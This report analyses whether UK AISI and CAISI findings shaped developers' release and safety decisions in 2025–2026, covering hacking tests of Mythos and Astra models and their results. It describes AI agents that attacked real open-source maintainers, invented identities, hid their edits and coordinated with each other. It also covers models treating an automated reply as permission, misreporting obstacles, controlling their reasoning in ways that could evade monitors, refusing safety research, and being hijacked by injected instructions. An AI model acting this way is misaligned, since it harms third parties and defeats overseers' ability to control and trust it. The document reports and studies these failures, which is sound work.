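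## Findings on dangerous capabilities, and decisions about release

A model's ability to break into a company's network draws mostly on skills the developer wanted it to have, so the developer can't treat it as a fault to repair, as it would a jailbreak. A model that writes and debugs code well can also search for security holes, and network defenders need that skill as much as attackers do. The developer's main options are therefore to restrict who can use the model, strengthen the safeguards around it, or delay the release until the safeguards are ready.

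Occasionally a developer can remove a dangerous capability itself. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it. Hacking skills would probably be harder to filter out, because they depend heavily on ordinary programming.

It is also harder to credit an institute with a developer's response to a capability finding, because any competent tester would discover that a model is very good at hacking, while few would find the same unusual jailbreak. The clearest evidence of an institute's influence would be a case where the institute judged a model more dangerous than the developer had, and the developer then acted on the institute's judgment.

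### Thresholds, and who decides that a model has crossed one

Developers' safety frameworks tie restrictions and delays to thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protection. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out the threshold for hacking in the company's Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023. A model reaches the "Critical" level, one above "High", if it can do either of these things:

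- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

At that level, OpenAI requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, because a model this good at hacking could do damage from inside the company's test systems even without a malicious user.

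The definition sets no threshold for how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a target must be, and OpenAI decided both itself for Astra. The definition also gives no particular weight to an institute's results. If UK AISI reported that a model had broken into every network the institute had built, OpenAI could treat this as strong evidence or reply that the networks were too easy.

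Anthropic also relies on its own judgement. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published for Claude Mythos Preview under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, assesses the risk that the model might harm an organisation by acting on its own. The company concluded that this risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models", based on evidence that included an alignment audit, internal use of the model, and monitoring of its training. It planned to show some outside reviewers the unredacted text and ask whether the redactions were appropriate.

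The same document shows that a release decision can affect a risk assessment. Anthropic considered the risks from outside use small enough to leave out because Mythos Preview was not generally available. A restriction can therefore be one reason for a low risk rating, as well as a result of a high one.

### Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on hacking challenges and on multi-step attacks against simulated networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, and the institute estimated that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Results were still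 improving at that limit, so a higher one would probably have produced more successes.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But even one success showed that a model could now carry out the whole attack.

The publication of UK AISI's results cannot have led Anthropic to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview, because the limit came first, although the two became public within two weeks of each other. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* refers to the model as already "announced on 7th April", and Anthropic's risk report of that date describes a limited release to a small set of customers.

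A private report could have reached Anthropic earlier, since the institute may have had the model before the announcement. But Anthropic had a sufficient reason of its own. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the company considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. A project of that size takes time to arrange, so Anthropic had probably decided well before 7 April that the model needed special treatment. Its staff were also using the model heavily and judged it "very capable" at cybersecurity. Because there is no firm date for a private report and the alternative explanation is so plausible, the private report's influence can be rated no higher than "possible".

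The Alignment Risk Update doesn't settle the question because it explicitly excludes intentional misuse, the danger that a restricted release most obviously addresses.

In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. The increase on The Last Ones, from three successes to six, could easily be luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. Anthropic was still describing Mythos as too powerful for general release. The new result may have strengthened Anthropic's reasons for keeping the restriction, but the restriction only continued, so there is no dated change to grade.

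OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of UK AISI's ranges. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI noted that it matched Mythos Preview on several hacking benchmarks and that its launch hadn't led to a catastrophe. UK AISI had reported similar abilities in both models, but OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with safeguards while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release. The institute's findings alone therefore didn't determine what a developer would do. The companies may have had different confidence in their safeguards, or different views about how much risk was acceptable.

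### Claude Fable 5

A government can also make the decision about release, as the US government may have done with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which launched in June 2026. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a personal blog post, recalls "Washington pulling the plug on Fable and Mythos" that month, and Fable's return in July with the government involved.

This passing remark is far too little to grade. It identifies neither an agency nor a reason, and it leaves unclear whether a CAISI evaluation played any part. A dated statement from Anthropic or the Commerce Department linking the suspension to a particular test would be much better evidence.

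If a CAISI finding did lead the government to order a suspension, that would be a stronger form of influence than any of the safeguard repairs in 2025. But the government would have compelled the company to act, so the case wouldn't show that Anthropic would have withdrawn a profitable model because CAISI had warned it privately or because the public had read the results.

### GPT-6 Astra: whose tests led to the pause?

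Most of what OpenAI said about its delay of Astra in August 2026 suggests that it was not responding to an institute. On 7 August the company wrote that "internal evaluations" over the previous few days and "expert assessments" had led it to conclude the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and monitoring of its reasoning for signs of risky actions.

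In the same statement, OpenAI said that it "will work with relevant government agencies" and selected safety organisations to test the model. If government testing was still to come on 7 August, a finding from it can't have caused a decision that OpenAI had already taken. Both the private report and publication are therefore "excluded" as causes of the pause. OpenAI doesn't say who made the expert assessments. Outsiders could have been involved, though it would be odd for the company to rely on a government institute's assessment and then describe government testing only as a plan.

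| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out the Critical level |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces the pause and says that government agencies will test Astra |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins a limited release |
| 28 September | UK AISI publishes its first post on Astra |
| 1 December | UK AISI publishes its test of Astra on a hardened network |

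A separate pause followed an incident in July, when OpenAI agents running a hacking evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it made its training systems more secure. It delayed some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. Astra played no part in the incident, but OpenAI applied the lessons to its safeguards. Some of the extra security that August was therefore a response to the incident rather than to any measurement of Astra's abilities.

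The Critical rating came three and a half weeks after the first warning. OpenAI based it on automated benchmarks and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Material about those flaws might have been in the training data, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws in V8 that had become public more recently. V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these flaws than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while working on them it discovered and used two previously unknown ones.

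The expert-led assessments fit the definition of Critical more closely because they used well-protected targets. Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

OpenAI doesn't name an institute in its account of the rating. But government testers could have had the model for several weeks by 1 September, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* mentions independent evaluations of Astra's out-of-scope actions in OpenAI's launch system card. An institute's private report is therefore a "possible" influence on the rating and on the limits that came with it, under which OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced hacking work.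 A published report is "excluded" as an influence because UK AISI published nothing about Astra until 28 September.

Outside testers added detail but did not reach a more alarming verdict. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved every challenge in simulated network attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94%. Astra also solved every challenge in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for Sol. It scored only slightly higher than Sol on avoiding detection, at 52% against 51%. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not successfully attacked "fully hardened targets".

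Irregular's result seems to conflict with OpenAI's rating, since both halves of the Critical definition involve hardened systems. Irregular may have used tougher targets or a stricter definition of "hardened", and OpenAI's experts may have drawn out more of the model's abilities. OpenAI still placed its model in a higher category than Irregular's result alone would have justified. A company trying to play down its model's dangers wouldn't do that, although a reputation for extraordinary ability also helps sell a model.

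### December 2026: a network with no planted way in

Three months after OpenAI's rating, UK AISI published its first evidence that Astra could defeat a hardened network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a new range, "Zero Energy", designed to test whether a model can find its own way through a well-defended company network. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to discover, but the designers did not build one into Zero Energy.

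UK AISI spent five months building the range with SpecterOps, an American security company. The NCSC, Britain's cyber-defence authority, helped review the range's defences. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC's review found no complete route to the target, and that the institute had expected no public model to finish the range in 2026.

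The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes three separate systems of user accounts, for general business, network management and research. The defences include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that looks for attacks on individual machines. The model starts on a computer with access to the network but no login details. It receives no guidance beyond its goal, which is to obtain the scrambled form of the password for the main administrator account in the research system.

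| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |

An unrelated technical problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs are much stronger evidence of reliability than Mythos Preview's three in ten. At 95% confidence, they imply a true success rate of at least 78% under the test conditions.

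The institute was also struck that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

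### How much the network test proves

The most serious caveat is that a misconfigured router in the range let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute's description of this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise". The results therefore provide little evidence of whether the models could have broken in from outside. UK AISI plans to correct the fault and run tests starting from both outside and inside the network.

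But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, so the mistake doesn't explain the difference between the models. The Astra models had clearly gained some ability that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked.

Several other conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- No security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- UK AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because of a technical conflict with the simulation.
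- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems.

The last condition may have made the test either easier or harder than a real attack. A larger network has more ways in, and old systems often make an attacker's job easier. UK AISI also ran the test with the internet off, so the models could not look up solutions, and it noted that better tools, more computing power or a human guide could have improved their performance. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute wanted readers to treat the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for what the models can do once inside a network like this one, but less convincing for a complete attack on a real company, because the router and the missing security team both favoured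 the models.

The models also ran without the hacking safeguards that apply to public users, so the test can't show how well those safeguards work.

### Who responded

The NCSC gave the first visible response to the finding, publishing advice to organisations alongside the results. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", break into some British company networks on their own. He added that the test didn't prove AI could reliably defeat any hardened organisation or avoid a capable security team.

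Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also advised them to cut unnecessary internet connections, install security updates on exposed systems within hours instead of days, and replace or disconnect old systems they can't update. He cited UK AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, and warned that abilities like Astra's would probably appear in such models during 2027.

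This advice doesn't count as a developer's response, but it may be the best use of the finding. OpenAI can restrict access to its own model, but it can't stop another company from releasing a similar one for anyone to download. Organisations that strengthen their networks gain some protection against all such models. A private report to OpenAI could not have warned thousands of British companies, and a study that looked only at developers would miss this effect of publication.

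Reports conflict on how OpenAI reacted. Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének* (2026) and UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, both drawing on The Guardian, report that OpenAI said the public version had stricter protections and that users needed separate approval for hacking-related work. Diario TI reports that the company didn't comment. OpenAI may have replied to one newspaper but not others, or Qubit and UNIAN may have repeated what the company said at the model's launch.

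OpenAI's statement described protections already in place and promised nothing new, so if it was a reply to UK AISI's publication, it was a mild one. The publication is a "possible" cause of the statement, because it isn't clear that OpenAI made the statement after seeing the published results. There is no evidence in this case of a new restriction or a changed safeguard.

GPT-6.2 Astra's Critical rating needs a separate grade. Constantin reports that UK AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, before its release, and that OpenAI gave it the rating at launch, about two weeks before the institute published. Publication is therefore "excluded" as a cause. A private report is a "possible" cause if OpenAI received the results in time, and the institute said its results supported the rating. But OpenAI had already rated the model's weaker predecessor Critical in September, so it would almost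 certainly have given GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating without UK AISI's results.

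## Findings of misbehaviour by models, and changes in training and testing

Until the summer of 2026, UK AISI normally gave models internet access in its hacking simulations so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It became stricter after models used that access to target real people in July. Mathur reported that UK AISI kept internet access off throughout its network test that December.

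Misbehaviour is harder for developers to fix than a jailbreak because they often don't know which part of the training produced it. They can still retrain the model, but closer monitoring or stricter rules for testing it may bring quicker results.

### The incident of July 2026

On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff soon found that an AI agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Within about an hour of the alert, the institute had stopped all runs and isolated the machines.

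The agents' task was to solve a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. UK AISI ran seven models through an existing simulation and a new one, 122 times in total, to compare the two. In 10 of these runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
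| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

(The institute attributes both of Sol's actions to a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5.)

The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub that later agents found and used. The messages offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and gave instructions for reusing the agent's accounts. One agent's decision may therefore have led to several of the recorded actions, and the institute traced most of the 19 to a single sustained effort by Mythos 5. If the runs had been independent, the gap between Mythos 5 and Sol would probably be too wide to put down to chance.

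In that effort, the agent looked up the open-source project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent real people messages and files to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run the code.

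The attack failed because a human maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no real-world harm but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were alert. In the technical report, which Willison quotes on his weblog, the institute wrote that it was "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that it was acting against real people.

### The institute's own errors

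UK AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as testers commonly did. It also listed several mistakes of its own:

- In a number of runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope.
- Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet for attacks or not to deceive people.
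- The institute had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring picked up the traffic only after the agent had acted.
- It had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. I also think the institute had more warning than its account suggests. A week earlier, its own report on cheating had described models attacking the wrong systems. It could hardly have predicted the fake identities, but it had good reason to expect agents to go outside the scope of a test.

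UK AISI then began requiring staff to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. It also began building finer network controls and live monitoring that can block an action, and it added checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. It started auditing old tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

These are the best-documented changes to follow from the incident. They don't count as responses in the sense used for the other cases, because the tester, not a developer, made them.

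### The developers' replies

UK AISI published its report on 4 August. Anthropic replied directly to it that day with a statement about the need for "a broader conversation" on safe testing. The publication is therefore a "documented" cause of the statement, in which Anthropic committed only to working with the institute and continuing its own investigation.

OpenAI talked mostly about a different incident. According to Axios, it disclosed on the same day that its models had broken into a real website during tests by Irregular, because the site had the same name as a fictional company in the exercise. OpenAI said it was working with Irregular on a white paper about containing models during tests, and it promised to convene evaluators. Either step could help prevent another incident like UK AISI's, but the Irregular incident was reason enough for both.

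On 31 August Anthropic described a longer list of measures. One of them, a halt to external cyber evaluations, had begun on 23 July, five days before UK AISI noticed the incident, so it can't have been a response. The halt apparently didn't cover UK AISI, since agents in its tests of Mythos 5 were misbehaving from 25 July.

The other measures are harder to judge. Anthropic improved its monitoring, made its training and test environments more secure, and set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. The partner requirements would make equal sense as a response to UK AISI's incident or to Anthropic's own incidents, which happened in tests built by an outside partner that had mistakenly left internet access on. Anthropic says some of its measures go further than was needed to address its own incidents. UK AISI could have influenced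 those measures, but the company doesn't mention any such influence.

### Anthropic's search for a cause

Anthropic later published an assessment of how its models had behaved in these incidents. By then it knew of four incidents, having missed one in its first search. It had searched about 481 million transcripts for others, using automated checks and then Claude, and had found none as serious.

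The company identified two recurring problems. One was biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish the task. Both were worst in Mythos 5. It had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and fifteen systems installed the package.

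Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. To test this, Anthropic reran the model from various points in the record, with its inputs edited to make the internet look more obviously real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it generally carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause in the training. It found that biased reasoning had become less common over successive models, and suspected that newer training environments were responsible. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. UK AISI's incident didn't cause the improvement in Opus 5, because that model was trained before the incident. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of AI benchmarks,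 had already published scores for Opus 5 by 24 July.

Anthropic also added new pre-release tests. One is a hacking exercise with no solution inside its scope, which is very close to the situation that the faulty prompt at UK AISI made agents believe they were in. The resemblance is only weak evidence that UK AISI influenced the test, because Anthropic says it based the new tests on its own incidents and those disclosed by other companies. The only outside incident it names is OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

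The assessment explicitly excludes UK AISI's incident, but Anthropic says it plans to assess those transcripts too, which could change its conclusions. Anthropic decided that its own four incidents were not a new kind of misalignment partly because no model had coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal its actions, whereas agents in the UK AISI incident did both. Training or monitoring aimed at agents that recruit each other or conceal their actions would match the institute's finding more closely than anything Anthropic has announced so far.

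On 23 October UK AISI published its own examination of why Mythos 5 attempted the attack. AISI says the examination draws wider lessons about how models behave and how to oversee them.

| Response to the July incident | Private report | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations (23 July) | Excluded | Excluded |
| Anthropic acknowledges the incident (4 August) | Possible | Documented |
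| OpenAI plans a white paper with Irregular (announced 4 August) | Possible | Excluded |
| OpenAI promises to convene evaluators | Possible | Possible |
| Anthropic adds monitoring and requirements for partners (reported 31 August) | Possible | Possible |
| Anthropic adds tests before release | Possible | Possible |
| Anthropic plans to assess UK AISI's transcripts | Documented | Possible |
| Claude Opus 5 behaves better than Mythos 5 | Excluded | Excluded |

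The private report is rated no higher than "possible" in most rows because neither company has said when the institute first told it about the incident. The plan to assess the transcripts is an exception because Anthropic names UK AISI's report as its source.

### Supply-chain attacks in a simulation

UK AISI then built a test for the same behaviour in a setting where it couldn't hurt anyone. It based the test on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects, and ran it on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release.

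In the test, a model gets a difficult hacking challenge that earlier attempts have failed to solve. The model has no internet access, but the test makes it look as if somebody left a connection on by accident, and other AI models generate the response to every command. The model can therefore try to send malicious code to a simulated project and argue with simulated reviewers.

OpenAI published the first results in Astra's system card on 3 September. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in scope, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to rule out the internet more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Astra wrote malicious contributions, created fake identities, and in some runs first made honest improvements to a project so that the project's developers would trust it.

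Testers can apparently prevent most of this misbehaviour with clearer instructions. In July, UK AISI hadn't told its agents to stay off the internet, and none of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents specified which systems were in scope. But a rate of 0.4% is still four attacks in every thousand runs, which is too many for a company that runs agents on a large scale.

Astra was more cautious than its predecessors in one way, because it often asked for permission, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), an automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automatic.

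Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and sometimes correctly pointed out the simulation's mistakes. This is a serious objection to the test, because a model that attacks only fake targets is far less worrying than one that attacks real ones. UK AISI answered that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly called real systems simulated before attacking them. Anthropic's work on Mythos 5 supports this answer, since that model also said the systems were simulated while its package was spreading to real computers. The objection still weakens the result, and the institute was running further experiments on it when OpenAI published the card.

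### Why the two rates differ

UK AISI published a much higher figure in its own post on 28 September. According to Help Net Security, Astra completed an attack 29.2% of the time, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. A reader who knew only the system card might conclude that Astra's rate had more than doubled within a month.

The two figures must come from different sets of runs. Astra's 29.2% can't come from 499 runs, because 145 attacks would be 29.1% and 146 would be 29.3%. Sol's 6.3% doesn't fit 499 or 500 runs either. Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol, or a multiple of those numbers. If there were only 48 runs per model, Astra's true rate could be anywhere from roughly 18% to 43%.

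A change in UK AISI's scenarios is a more likely reason for the rise than a stricter definition, which would lower the rate by counting only completed attacks. The system card mentions a subset of runs that were "more likely to elicit out-of-scope behavior", and a comparison based on such runs would give higher rates for every model. Neither OpenAI's card nor Help Net Security's account confirms this explanation.

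It is therefore safest to compare results within each set. In the first set, clearer instructions reduced the attacks about thirtyfold, and in the second, Astra attacked four to five times as often as Sol. Comparing Astra's 12% with Sol's 6.3% would mix the two sets and make the models look more alike than they were.

### A finding that contradicted the launch

The institute's post mainly added the comparison with Sol, for which OpenAI's card gave no figure in this test. The comparison was also awkward for OpenAI, which had said at launch that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

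In the launch announcement, OpenAI reported results from its own test, which was built on lessons from the Hugging Face incident and gives a model a task that is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in public versions, Sol went beyond the permitted targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

Both results could be right. Astra may obey clear limits better than Sol but overstep more when the limits are vague, which would fit the large effect of UK AISI's rewritten instructions. Or Astra may have recognised that OpenAI's test was a test. In what appears to be the same test, OpenAI found that Astra often reasoned about whether the task was intentionally impossible. Either way, OpenAI's claim that Astra was "better at staying within scope" was too broad, and OpenAI already had UK AISI's private findings on Astra when it made that claim.

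OpenAI did add a relevant safeguard at launch. It began monitoring all tool use by the public version of Astra for signs of misaligned behaviour, which it said took significant computing power. UK AISI's private report is a "possible" cause, but OpenAI attributes the design to its experience of running Astra internally, and the Hugging Face incident had already given it strong reason to add monitoring. Publication is "excluded" as a cause because the monitoring started the day the finding was published.

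The developer made no visible response specifically to UK AISI's post of 28 September. The system card's change log lists revisions on 9, 22 and 29 September, none of which concerns the institute's results. The 29 September revision, the only one after the post, adds an appendix about a different product.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day of UK AISI's post, the press reported that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

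A government institute reported that an OpenAI model left its authorised scope, and OpenAI withheld its next model, GPT-6.1, for the same failing. This looks like a clear case of influence. After describing the institute's results, Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* said that OpenAI had suspended GPT-6.1 "for this very reason" (in translation).

The timing rules out the post as a cause. OpenAI would have had to read it, reconsider a planned release and let the news reach journalists, all within a day. OpenAI also attributed its decision to internal tests, which must have taken place earlier.

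The private report is a more plausible influence, because OpenAI had known since before 3 September that UK AISI had seen Astra leave its scope. That could have made its staff test GPT-6.1 more carefully for the same fault. But they had other reasons to do so. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and in the week before the post the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website with health statistics. Without UK AISI's report, OpenAI would very probably still have tested whether GPT-6.1 stayed within its scope. OpenAI's other complaint, about how the model described its work, has no counterpart in the institute's simulations.

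The incidents of that summer led UK AISI to build its simulation and OpenAI to build its own scope test, so both were looking for the same fault at the same time. This common cause would make the institute's findings and the company's decisions resemble each other even if neither had influenced the other.

The private report is therefore a "possible" cause of the shelving, and the institute's post is "excluded". The system card, which made part of the finding public on 3 September, is also "possible" because it came out early enough to have had an effect, though nothing suggests that it did. The private report's grade would rise if OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 had failed UK AISI's simulation or a copy of it.

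### Did GPT-6.2 Astra improve?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it shelved GPT-6.1. The obvious check would be to rerun UK AISI's simulation on the new model, with the same scenarios and both versions of the instructions, but no result of such a retest has been found. The institute's December test of GPT-6.2 Astra measured whether the model could break into a network. The model had no internet access in that test, so the results can't show whether it would misuse a connection.

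Some indirect evidence comes from OpenAI's own summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to the summary, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this called "Blocker Deception".

The omission of obstacles is surprising, because OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly over how that model reported its work. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1, but outsiders can't tell without figures for GPT-6.1. OpenAI's summary gives no reason to think that GPT-6.2 acts outside its scope less often than GPT-6 did.

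Another of UK AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra has something closer to a follow-up. The institute measured how well the model could control its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of misbehaviour. Astra followed instructions about what its reasoning should look like in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. It could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing any reasoning, roughly those that take a person 31 minutes instead of under 4. UK AISI warned that some of these problems might have been in the training data. The institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but didn't test whether it would.

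OpenAI took this seriously in the system card and said it was investigating the causes. Its own tests had given similar results, so UK AISI's report is only a "possible" reason for the investigation. Despite any changes OpenAI made, the company reported that its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

UK AISI also made a more practical complaint, that up to 80% of the summaries of the models' reasoning were missing on long simulated attacks. It planned to read these summaries to monitor its own hacking tests. OpenAI could respond by supplying the summaries, without retraining its models. This would also help the institute avoid a repeat of what happened in July.

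### Models that refused to help with safety research

Refusing to do a task can also be misbehaviour. In a study posted in April 2026, UK AISI found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to do AI safety research. It found almost no refusals in later tests of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

The study mainly tested whether models would secretly sabotage such research. AI Tech Connect, a technology site, reports that the study used 270 scenarios and four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5. UK AISI rewrote the code of eight real research projects to look like internal work at Anthropic, and another Claude model simulated the responses to the tested model's commands.

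A refusal is less dangerous than sabotage because the researcher notices it at once. It could still do harm if companies come to rely on AI for their research. A model that refuses to help study how to control AI systems, but helps make them more powerful, would slow safety research relative to capabilities research.

The drop in refusals is consistent with UK AISI's findings having had an effect. AISI first posted about these evaluations on 26 November 2025, several months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and had probably told the company about the refusals even earlier. But Anthropic is not known to have credited the institute with the change or described any training aimed at reducing the refusals.

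Anthropic would also have had good reason to make the change on its own. The scenarios imitated work at Anthropic, whose staff use Claude heavily, so a model that refused the institute's simulated researchers would probably have refused real ones, who would have complained long before anyone published a paper. Models can also have low refusal rates without the institute having reported a problem with them. UK AISI found very few refusals in its safety-research tests of GPT-6 Astra, but it had reported frequent refusals only in Claude models.

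The test may have changed as well. UK AISI described its April 2026 post on sabotage as an update to its methods, and a model may refuse less often because the new scenarios look more like ordinary work. Testing Sonnet 4.5 on the later version would show how much of the drop in refusals reflects a difference between the models rather than a change in the test. Until somebody does that, or Anthropic explains what it changed, both the private report and the publication are "possible" causes of the drop.

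## Developers that did not take part, and models withheld from testing

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies, are not among the developers known to have a testing agreement with UK AISI or CAISI. The institutes can still test their models because both companies let anyone download the parameters. These cases are useful for judging whether publication matters. OpenAI and Anthropic had usually read a private report before the findings were published, so publication had little left to change. But if a company first learns of a flaw from a government website and then fixes it, a private report can't be the reason.

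In practice, the effects of publication are hard to separate from those of private reports. The institutes' announcements about Chinese models don't mention private reports, so it is unknown whether any were made. CAISI could have emailed DeepSeek before publishing, although it had no agreement to do so. DeepSeek could also have found the same flaws itself or heard about them from other researchers. A repair could be credited to publication only if it closely matched the published finding.

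### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the evaluation compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

Two of the findings concerned security, and DeepSeek could have acted on both:

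- **Hijacking.** CAISI tried to divert AI agents from their tasks with malicious instructions. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to obey than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.
- **Jailbreaks.** Under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

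R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the other two presumably did worse. CAISI also found that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's models, and that one American model cost 35% less to run than DeepSeek's for similar performance. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

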